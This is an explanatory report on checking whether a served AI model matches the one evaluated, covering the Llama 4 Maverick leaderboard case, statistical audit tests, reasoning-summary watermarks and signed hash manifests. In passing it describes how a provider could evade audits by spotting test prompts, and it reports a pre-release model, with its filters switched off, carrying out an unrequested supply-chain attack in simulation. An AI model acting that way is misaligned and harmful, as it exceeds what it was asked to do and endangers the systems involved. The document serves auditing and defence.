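# Verifying that a served AI model matches the weights that were evaluated

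## What it means for a served model to match the tested one

Most people use large AI models over the internet, through a company that runs the model on its servers. Regulators, independent evaluators and customers test these models for accuracy, dangerous abilities or how well people like the answers. They then assume the results apply to whatever the company serves under the same name. The name alone gives them little reason to assume this, because the company can change the model behind it, deliberately or by accident, and people outside may not notice.

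The provider is the party that runs the model and answers requests, whether or not it developed the model. An auditor is any outside party that wants to confirm which model is answering, such as a government body, an evaluator or a paying customer. Substitution means serving a model other than the one named or tested, whether on purpose or by mistake.

### Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard

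On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave Maverick a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website that computes chess-style ratings from visitors' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), this put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the rating belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick it offered for download.

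The difference came out within days. Testers found that Maverick did worse elsewhere than on LMArena, even with the instructions Meta recommended, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Researchers found in Meta's documentation that the company had sent LMArena a version "optimized for conversationality". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes with their prompts and replies. In these, the experimental Maverick's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When LMArena applied its correction for length and formatting, that version fell from second place to fifth. The site also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

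The drop of thirty places overstates how much weaker the public version was. The Decoder pointed out that many models on the list are only a few points apart, and that some older systems ranked above widely used models from Anthropic. Still, the version of Maverick that people could download was not the one that had ranked second.

In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. A Meta spokesperson answered that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge noted that the submission broke no explicit rule. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found his own company,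 later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had little reason to be kind to Meta, but his account is consistent with Meta's small print.

Two things made this mismatch easy to catch. Meta had disclosed it, if quietly, and the public version was there for LMArena to run beside the submitted one. With a closed model, whose developer keeps the files, an outsider has neither unless the developer chooses to help. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in a single month before the Llama 4 release, and found no guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard matches the one customers reach. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.)

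The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a provider that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the pre-release model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the list until it can retest it. Arena also marks the score as preliminary until enough visitors have voted on the model after its release. Those votes would probably expose another gap as wide as Maverick's, but Arena relies on the provider's written confirmation to rule out smaller differences.

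### What there is to match

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion. The weights, together with the architecture that specifies how to combine them, determine what the model computes. Developers save copies of the model during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints of one model can behave quite differently, because the developer kept training between them to change the model's behaviour.

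To answer a request, the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and transforms those numbers through dozens of layers, producing intermediate values called activations. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token, usually with some deliberate randomness, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token.

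The serving stack is everything around the weights that shapes a reply. It includes the software that runs the calculation, the number format, the filters that block certain requests or answers, the routing that assigns requests to machines, and the system prompt, which is text the provider places before the user's own.

The number format determines much of the cost of serving a model. Quantization means storing the weights, or computing with them, at lower precision. Meta advertised that Scout, with 109 billion weights, fits on a single NVIDIA H100 chip if each weight takes four bits. The weights would fill about 218 gigabytes at sixteen bits and about 55 at four, and an H100 commonly has 80. But four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest one, which shifts the logits slightly. Whether the quantized copy is still "the same model" depends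 on whether one compares the files, which have almost nothing in common, or the answers, many of which may be hard to tell apart.

A hash gives an exact test of whether two files match. It is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and a manifest lists a model's files with the hash of each. A developer can publish these hashes while keeping the files secret. This commits the developer to one set of weights, and an auditor who later gets access to the files can check that they match the published hashes. But a file's hash doesn't show what a server computes when a customer's request arrives.

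For replies no test is as sharp, because even an honest provider cannot always reproduce its own. Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps matters. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second does the same, so the result is 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first step gives 0.8, the second gives 100.8, and the result is 101.

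Real chips keep more digits, but they split sums of thousands of terms among many small units, and the order of addition can change with the hardware, the software and the number of other requests in progress. This causes nondeterminism, meaning small differences between runs of the same model on the same input. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting on verifying AI systems, names the order of addition and expert routing as causes. Some models, including Maverick, send each token through only a few of their many parts, or "experts", and a tiny difference can presumably send a token to a different expert. Usually only distant decimal places change, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide which one is chosen, and the replies from the two runs then diverge.

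So an auditor who demands identical text will accuse honest providers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, define honesty by probabilities instead. For every prompt x and every possible reply y, the service should give that reply as often as the named model would:

P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

Matching the tested model's output probabilities doesn't imply matching its files, or vice versa. A provider with the right files can change the probabilities by adding a line to the system prompt. In principle, a provider with different files could produce the same probabilities. Even an honest provider matches them only up to rounding, so an auditor running statistical tests from outside has to allow some tolerance, and a careful substitution can go undetected within it.

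### Three ways to differ

The plainest mismatch is a difference in weights, as with Maverick. This can also happen in safety testing, where evaluators may receive an early checkpoint of a model that the developer is still training. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an "early" version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, taken from an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger "April" version. Anthropic released the April version to participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme, but the evaluation organisation METR tested the early one. METR's May 2026 chart gives "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long.

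METR labelled its result correctly, but problems arise when readers ignore the label. Epoch AI treats the existence of two versions as one clue to why some people thought Mythos Preview was barely better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yet on Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Applying the weaker checkpoint's result to the stronger one makes the stronger one look safer than it is, which is the worse kind of error in a test of dangerous abilities.

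A provider can also run the same weights through a different computation. In September 2025, after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had got worse, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*. It traced the complaints to three faults that overlapped in August and early September (summarised in InfoQ, 2025). The first was a routing error connected with the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong in the context. A user who asked in English might find a Thai word in the answer, and a programmer might find an obvious syntax error. This fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.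 The third was a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. It disrupted the step that selects the most probable tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms on each kind, which made the complaints hard to interpret. The second fault did not affect the platforms of other companies that resell Claude. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 on one of those platforms in the last week of August would have seen nothing wrong, even though Anthropic's direct customers were getting stray Thai text in their responses.

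All of this is Anthropic's own account. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, also quotes the company as stating that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That may well be true, and the detail of the postmortem makes it more credible. But a customer in August could not tell a compiler bug from an unannounced switch to a cheaper model. Hashing the weight files would not have helped, since on this account the files were intact throughout.

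In the remaining case, the weights and arithmetic match but the surrounding system differs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so a test of Mythos 5.1 shows what the shared weights can do but reveals little about which requests Fable 5.1 will accept. Evaluators sometimes want to test a model without its safeguards, to see what it does if they fail or someone gets around them. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, switching off the company's cyber classifiers, the filters that catch requests for help with hacking. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model carried out a supply-chain attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs in a simulation. That figure doesn't estimate how often the public service would behave this way. Nor would a low rate on the public service be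 evidence that the weights are harmless, since the filters are on there.

Even under Arena's current rules, a provider can choose the system prompt for its listed model. A customer who gets the same weights without that prompt may get noticeably different answers.

Fallback routing fits more than one of these categories. Some services pass certain requests to a second model, for instance when a filter stops the first from answering. When Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 its top score in September 2026, it listed the entry as "max with fallback", disclosing that the score belongs to a combination of models. A customer who compared each reply with the Opus weights alone might find some that came from another model, even though nobody had deceived them.

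### Why mismatches happen

The most common reason a served model differs from the tested one is probably routine updating. Providers improve their models, fix faults and tighten filters, often without changing the model's name. The EU AI Act attaches duties to some of these changes. When providers aren't trying to hide the changes, dated version labels would solve most of the problem if applied strictly.

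Money is a stronger motive for concealment. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that charges for the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 but serves the 70-billion-weight version, or a heavily quantized copy of the larger one. They also describe a milder practice: a provider under heavy load diverts requests to a less busy variant. In both cases, customers don't get the model they asked for, and researchers may publish results under the wrong model's name.

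A provider may also prepare a special version for the test, as Meta did. The provider does this to impress the tester, so it will take care over exactly the replies the tester sees.

In tampering, an insider or intruder alters the weights or the software, and the provider unknowingly serves the result. A method that only checks whether the provider is honest would miss this threat, because an honest provider may not know that its model has been altered. Tampering gives developers their own reason to want verification, which *AViD Workshop 2026* lists among the incentives for it. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that anyone can trace them to a specific set of weights.

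### Four questions and a rule for sampling

An outside party who wants to confirm that a served model matches the tested one has to answer four questions:

1. Are the tested files the committed files?
2. Did the server load them?
3. Did they produce this reply?
4. Is that so for every reply?

Maverick fails the first, because the version LMArena tested was not the one Meta published. A provider that publishes correct hashes but runs a quantized copy to save memory passes the first and fails the second. Fallback routing can cause a failure at the third, because another model may write the answer while the right files are loaded on a different machine. A provider that serves the genuine model to nine customers in ten can pass the first three on any reply the auditor examines.

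A service could satisfy all four questions and still behave differently from the tested system, because the questions concern weights and the filters may have changed. Part of the remedy is to commit to the system prompt and filters as well. They are also files, so a manifest can list them next to the weights.

The fourth question usually comes down to sampling, since checking every reply is expensive. Suppose a share p of replies comes from another model and the auditor checks n replies at random. Each check misses the substitution with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of catching at least one substituted reply is

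1 − (1 − p)^n

If a provider diverts 1% of replies (p = 1%), about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. For small shares, the number of checks needed is roughly 3/p, so a provider that diverts one reply in a thousand requires about 3,000. Larger shares need fewer checks. If every Sonnet 4 request that the routing error affected in its worst hour had been recognisable, 18 random checks within that hour would have been enough. The number of checks therefore depends on the smallest share of diverted replies worth catching, and hardly at all on how many replies the service sends.

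The formula assumes that a check never errs. If a check detects a substituted reply only half the time, the effective share halves, and the auditor needs about 600 checks at p = 1%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1% of genuine replies, perhaps because of rounding, 95% of audits with 300 checks will raise at least one alarm against an honest provider. A single flag therefore doesn't prove substitution, and the auditor has to test whether there are more flags than the error rate explains. Nondeterminism is a central difficulty for verification because it can cause these false alarms.

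The formula also assumes that the provider cannot tell a check from an ordinary request. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could break that assumption by comparing incoming prompts with known test questions, then sending the matches to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Among the replies the auditor sees, p is then zero, so more checks will not help. Either the checks must look like ordinary traffic, or the provider must commit to its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

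## Testing from outside: the audit of 31 Llama endpoints

Llama is the easiest kind of model to audit from outside, because Meta publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable chips can run them, generate as many replies as a test needs, and compare these with the replies a company sells under the same name. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin report making this comparison in the summer of 2024 for 31 commercial endpoints, where an endpoint is the address at which one provider offers one model. At 11 of them, the replies did not fit Meta's weights. The audits needed no cooperation from the providers and cost less than a dollar each.

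### Comparing two sets of replies

The auditor picks some prompts and sends each one several times to the provider and to a local copy of the model, with the same settings. If the provider is honest, both sets of replies come from the same probability distribution, so the auditor looks for evidence that they don't. Gao and colleagues measured the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar replies are within each set with how similar they are across the two:

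MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the reference weights, z and z′ are two replies from the provider, and E is the average over all such pairs of replies to the same prompt. The kernel, k, measures how similar two texts are. When one model produced both sets of replies, a reply resembles those in the other set as much as those in its own, and the MMD is zero.

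The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, or the same character when the provider returns only text. It is named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ.

Suppose every reply is either "yes" or "no". The reference model answers "yes" half the time, and the provider's model answers "yes" 80% of the time. Two reference replies agree with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and two provider replies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reference reply and a provider reply agree with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The MMD is then 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

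Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts only identical replies. With enough data it would reveal any difference, but two replies of fifty tokens are rarely identical, so a small sample may contain no matches. The Hamming kernel needs far fewer replies but isn't guaranteed to detect every difference. The preprint of their paper, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), explains in an appendix that the Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. It therefore can't distinguish a model that answers "red car" or "blue van" equally often from one that answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often, although the two never give the same reply.

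Random variation between finite samples makes the MMD nonzero even when the provider is honest. To measure this variation, the researchers drew two sets of replies from the reference weights, computed the MMD between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of those 1,000 values that are at least as large as the MMD measured for the provider. An auditor who rejects the provider's claim whenever the p-value is below 0.05 has a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider.

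An auditor with few reference replies can instead pool the two sets, randomly split the pool into two new sets many times, and count how often the new sets differ as much as the original ones did. This needs no extra replies, but it may miss more substitutions.

### What the test can detect

Before auditing the endpoints, Gao and colleagues tried the test on substitutions they had made themselves. They took 25 passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia in five languages, asked the model to continue each for up to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt. With the false-positive rate at 5%, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own output.

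The median covers very different cases. Auditors often receive only text, so they have to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. Under those conditions, the test always detected a four-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the version with 8 billion weights, but detected an eight-bit copy only 7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms alone. When a different model replaced the 8B version, the test detected the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 75% of trials and models from other families every time.

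The researchers gave Llama 3 8B additional training on 1,000 programming examples and then tested it on Wikipedia passages. After only one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time.

### Eleven flags

The researchers made the commercial audit stricter. They lowered the false-positive rate to 1% and compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, flagging it only if it differed from both. They also repeated each test on ten samples and required at least half of them to reject. All four Llama models got the Wikipedia prompts, and the two smaller ones also got programming tasks and general instructions. Counting an endpoint as flagged if it failed on any kind of prompt gives these totals:

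| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

These results are from July and August 2024, and Anyscale withdrew its endpoints while the study was still running. The results are poor evidence of what any of the companies serves now.

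The flags are unlikely to be due to chance, since an unmodified endpoint would fail the test only about 1% of the time and would have had to fail about half the time to be flagged. But a flag doesn't identify the cause. A provider may have quantized the weights to save money, added a watermark, or introduced a bug in the code that picks the next token. Perplexity's replies varied less than they should have. Lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, would have that effect even with the right weights. Still, by MMD, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is.

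The auditor's own setup can also cause a false flag. Serving software wraps each user message in a chat template, which marks who is speaking. The standard template for Llama 3.1 includes the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that their prompts' token counts differed from those the providers reported, so they used the older Llama 3 template, which gave matching counts. Without this check, they could have flagged honest providers just because the providers' template left out the date.

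A pass is weak evidence too. Together was one of only two providers that disclosed a change likely to alter the replies, in its case quantization, and it passed every test. Given how rarely the test caught an eight-bit copy, that is not surprising. (Liang is a co-founder of Together. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the work before publication.)

The MMD also doesn't measure quality. On the programming tasks, where software can check the answers, differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Some pairs of endpoints had a large MMD mainly because both were usually wrong, in different ways.

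### Using each prompt once

A provider could notice an audit that sends the same 25 prompts ten times each, because this is an unusual way to use a language model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed an audit that looks more like normal traffic. They took 100 prompts from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT and sent each to the provider once. On their own machine, they ran the reference model 100 times on each prompt.

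The software then scores each reply by finding every token's rank among the reference model's predictions for the next token and averaging the logarithms of those ranks, so less predictable replies score higher. The auditor finds the position of the provider's reply among the 100 local ones, ordered by score. If both come from the same model, every position is equally likely, so the positions over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

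Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that used another model for a share of its replies, ranging from none to all, and averaged the power over these shares. A test that raised an alarm 5% of the time regardless of the data would score 0.05.

| Eight- or four-bit copy of | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, four bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, four bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, four bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
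| Llama 3.2 3B, eight bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, eight bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, eight bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test is better at finding four-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test reliably finds eight-bit copies. Both were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt meant to switch off a model's safeguards, and the rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. That result may matter more to a safety regulator than the quantization results.

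The same experiments show that a test's actual false-positive rate can exceed its stated one. When Zhu and colleagues ran the genuine models on a different NVIDIA chip, the MMD test rejected them 8% to 14% of the time instead of 5%, and the rank-based test rejected them 6% to 9% of the time. The MMD test also rejected one commercial host of Mistral 7B in every trial. The host was dropping the leading space from each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

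### Eight-bit copies and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tested several ways of identifying a model from its text, and most failed to detect quantization. They trained classifiers to tell original models from their eight-bit copies, using 10,000 samples of each. The classifiers were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model to identify itself usually reveals its family and developer, but questions about size or precision got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A line in the system prompt can also change the identity a model states. Quantization barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B correctly answered 78.2% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its eight-bit copy 77.8%.

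The MMD test had less than 20% power, and usually about 5%, to detect eight-bit copies of smaller models, even when every reply came from the copy. It did better on larger models when every reply came from the copy, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth did.

The formula explains most of this drop. If a share s of replies comes from a substitute Q and the rest from the genuine model P, the provider's distribution is (1 − s)P + sQ, which differs from P by s(Q − P). The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks by a factor of s². In the yes/no example, a provider that uses the substitute for a fifth of its replies answers "yes" 56% of the time, and the MMD falls from 0.18 to 4% of that, or 0.0072.

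Chance fluctuations in the MMD between honest sets are roughly inversely proportional to the number of replies. To keep the same power when only a share s of replies is substituted, an auditor therefore needs about 1/s² times as many replies. That is 25 times as many for a fifth and 10,000 times as many for 1%, which raises the number from 250 to 2.5 million. The previous section's estimate of 300 checks for a 1% share assumed that the auditor could recognise a substituted reply, but here no single reply reveals the substitution. An auditor might be able to afford millions of replies from a small model, but with that much data the test would also detect harmless differences between two kinds of chip, which could be larger than the effect of the substitution.

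Like the sampling rule, these calculations fail if the provider can recognise an audit. Using ordinary prompts and sending each only once makes an audit harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

Some services return each token's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Cai and colleagues found log-probabilities much more informative than text, and sensitive enough in principle to reveal quantization. But they also vary with the chip and the software, and the provider decides whether to return them. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not return them, and several providers had restricted related features after researchers used those features to reconstruct a model's full output scores. Cai and colleagues concluded that no text-based method is reliable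 against a determined provider, and looked to trusted hardware instead.

### One-word answers

Language models don't pick numbers at random, and their favourites differ from model to model. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o mostly alternates between 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5 favours 47, and Qwen3-Max said 42 all thirty times. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used such biases to fingerprint models with a test that needs only one short answer per question. The questions ask for a random number, letter, word, colour, animal or city, a favourite number or colour, or the result of a coin flip. They are asked in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving 40 combinations of question and language. Bruckner put each combination 15 or 30 times to 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Collecting all 326,047 replies cost $34.44.

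Bruckner compared two models by computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions for each question, then averaging across questions. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The auditor accepts a claimed identity if the average is below a threshold. With the threshold set so that the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts others, both error rates were 7.3%. With eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 questions, both rates were 10.6%.

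At a false-positive rate of 7.3%, an auditor who checked a hundred honest endpoints would wrongly accuse about seven. The number would probably be higher in practice, because Bruckner's "genuine" comparisons split one collection of replies in half, whereas a real audit compares one provider with a reference somewhere else. OpenRouter sends requests for one model to several providers, which made it possible to measure the effect of this difference. The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's replies, 0.23 between the same model at two providers, and 0.46 between two different models.

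In 10 of 34 such pairs, two providers of the same model were farther apart than the closest 5% of different models. Bruckner overstates this by describing it as more than distinct models typically differ. The typical difference between distinct models is 0.46, and one of the more striking pairs, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI, was 0.39 apart. The most extreme pair, two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B, did exceed the typical difference, at 0.72. Bruckner lists updated weights, agreed quantization and caching as innocent explanations and accuses nobody of fraud. Without the providers' records, nobody can say how many of the ten were substitutions rather than false alarms.

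A provider would struggle to recognise every possible wording of the questions because they are so ordinary, but Bruckner left it to future work to check that rewording doesn't change the fingerprint. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series, because their one-word answers come from a hidden calculation.

### When the auditor has no weights

Auditors have no local copy of a closed model, but they can use the developer's own service as a reference instead. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, did this to audit gateways, companies that resell access to models from several developers. They collected answers from 24 models through the developers' own services, on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and trained a classifier to recognise each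 model by features such as correctness and the number of reasoning steps. On fresh answers from the same services, the classifiers averaged 0.968 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

Lin and colleagues then audited ten gateways, which they kept anonymous, and reported that some replaced the advertised model without telling users. They also held 25-turn conversations to look for a switch partway through, for instance by checking whether the model could still recall what the user had told it at the start. An audit like this can show that a reseller isn't passing on what the developer sells, but not that the developer sells what an evaluator tested.

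Developers of open-weight models have reason to check outside hosts themselves, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, for example, has a vendor verifier for its Kimi K2 model. The developer knows the correct template and settings, so it can avoid some of the false alarms an outsider might raise. But a developer that sells access to its own model also competes with the hosts it is judging.

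A provider willing to cooperate can make its model easier to recognise. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a secret watermark for the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside the answer. Before deployment, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on for each model that makes it use those tokens more often in its summaries. The auditor can later check a summary using only its text and the key. If the claimed model's tokens are not common enough, that model probably didn't write the summary.

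With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics and 97.5% on general questions. The lowest rate was 87.4%, for one pair of models. The main tests used four models with at most 7 billion weights. Eight-bit copies were usually easy to spot, but for the smallest model the method caught only 11% of them on mathematics and 4% on programming. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced average detection on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the watermarked summaries passed as the genuine model 63% of the time.

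Zhang and colleagues say that the evidence covers only the summary, not the answer. If separate systems produce the two, a provider could run the genuine model only for the summary. The method also requires the provider to let the auditor enrol the right model at the start.

An auditor can check whether a service has changed without the provider's cooperation because, as Gao and colleagues note, the reference set in their test can consist of earlier replies from the same endpoint. An evaluator could save a few thousand replies during its tests and send the same prompts again each month. If the MMD test then finds a significant difference, something has probably changed, though not necessarily the weights. A customer with saved replies from July 2025 might have had evidence of Anthropic's faults in August, provided their requests went to the affected servers.

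If the test doesn't reject, this suggests that the service still behaves much like the model that was first sampled, which may not have been the evaluated one. A provider that served a quantized copy from the first day would pass every month, because each test would compare two samples from that same copy. Meta's experimental Maverick would also have passed if LMArena had compared it only with itself.

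An evaluator that ran the tested files itself and kept the replies is better placed, because it knows those replies came from the tested model. A rejection would then be evidence that the public service differs from what the evaluator tested, though an added system prompt could explain the difference. Without a rejection, the service could still be running an eight-bit copy of the model or sending a few per cent of its customers to another one. To find out which files the service loads, the auditor needs evidence from the provider or its machines.

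## Signed lists of file hashes: the OpenSSF model-signing standard

The developer signs the manifest so an auditor can verify that it came from the developer. Software companies have long signed their programs in a similar way, so users can check who published a download and whether anyone has altered it.

On 4 April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a free tool that signs AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explained that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. Models often pass between them through public hubs such as Hugging Face, where users had no way to check that an uploaded model was the one its developer intended. The project's leaders came from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In June 2025 they published the signature format as a specification,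 OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

### From files to a signature

The process has five steps:

1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which defines how to cut text into tokens). It can split very large files into pieces and hash each piece separately.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
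4. The tool packs the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them into a small separate file called a Sigstore bundle. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. To verify a copy, the recipient runs the tool on it. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's documentation, it first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed hashes.

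A single signature covers the whole manifest because signing each file separately would let people mix files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. A provider could then combine this month's weights with last month's tokenizer, and every file would still pass verification.

### Changing one byte

The table shows an example model with three files. It uses made-up four-character hashes, but a real SHA-256 hash, the most common kind, has 64 characters. After the developer signs the manifest, someone changes one byte in the weights file, `model.safetensors`.

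| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| `tokenizer.json` | b27c | b27c |
| `model.safetensors` | 91d4 | e60b |

The signature is still valid, because nobody has touched the manifest. The comparison fails on the third file, and the tool rejects the model.

The attacker could try to hide the change by writing e60b into the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the signature check would fail because the developer signed a list containing 91d4. If the attacker signed the new list with another key, the signature would be valid and the hashes would match, but the signer would not be the developer. The verifier therefore has to specify in advance whose signature to accept.

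Missing files also cause a failure. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleted the configuration file and ran the check again. The tool reported "Signature mismatch", which is a little misleading because the signature itself was still valid. Extra files should cause a failure too, though the tool has an option to ignore them. NVIDIA applies the same format to instructions and scripts for AI agents, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends the strict setting, which rejects extra files, for production releases. An auditor should also use this setting, because an added file may change how the software runs the model.

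### Who signed, and who can see it

A public key is only a number, so the verifier needs to know whose it is. They can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement, usually from an organisation called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular person or company. Developers can use their own certificates with OMS, but the tool's default is Sigstore, a set of free services for signing software.

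With Sigstore, a developer signs in through a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated training system identifies itself. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate tied to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, so the developer has no permanent key to guard. Anyone who takes over the account could still sign models as the developer.

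Sigstore makes such misuse easier to discover by recording each signature and certificate in a public transparency log. Entries can be added to the log but not changed or removed. The bundle includes a proof that the log contains the signature, and a verifier can still check this proof after the certificate expires. An employee who signs an unauthorised model under the company's name leaves a public record, but the company has to monitor the log to notice it.

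The log could also help an auditor who suspects that a developer gave an evaluator one set of files and customers another. It prevents the developer from denying that it signed either set or changing the date of either signature. But the auditor still has to find out which manifest customers are getting. A developer can sign two different manifests, and two entries in the log aren't suspicious in themselves, because developers often release new versions. Google's claim that public logging makes such "split-view" attacks impossible, so that every user gets exactly the same model, is therefore too strong.

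A company can also run Sigstore privately. This may help it catch its own rogue employees, but a log that only the company can read is of little use to outsiders.

### The same weights at lower precision

Suppose an evaluator tested the three files with sixteen bits per weight, and the provider serves an eight-bit copy. Quantization changes the hash of `model.safetensors` from 91d4 to, say, 07ac. The check fails just as it would if the provider had loaded another company's model, because similar files don't have similar hashes. Converting the weights to a different file format changes the hash even if they aren't rounded, because the tool currently hashes files and pieces of files, not the arrays of weights inside them.

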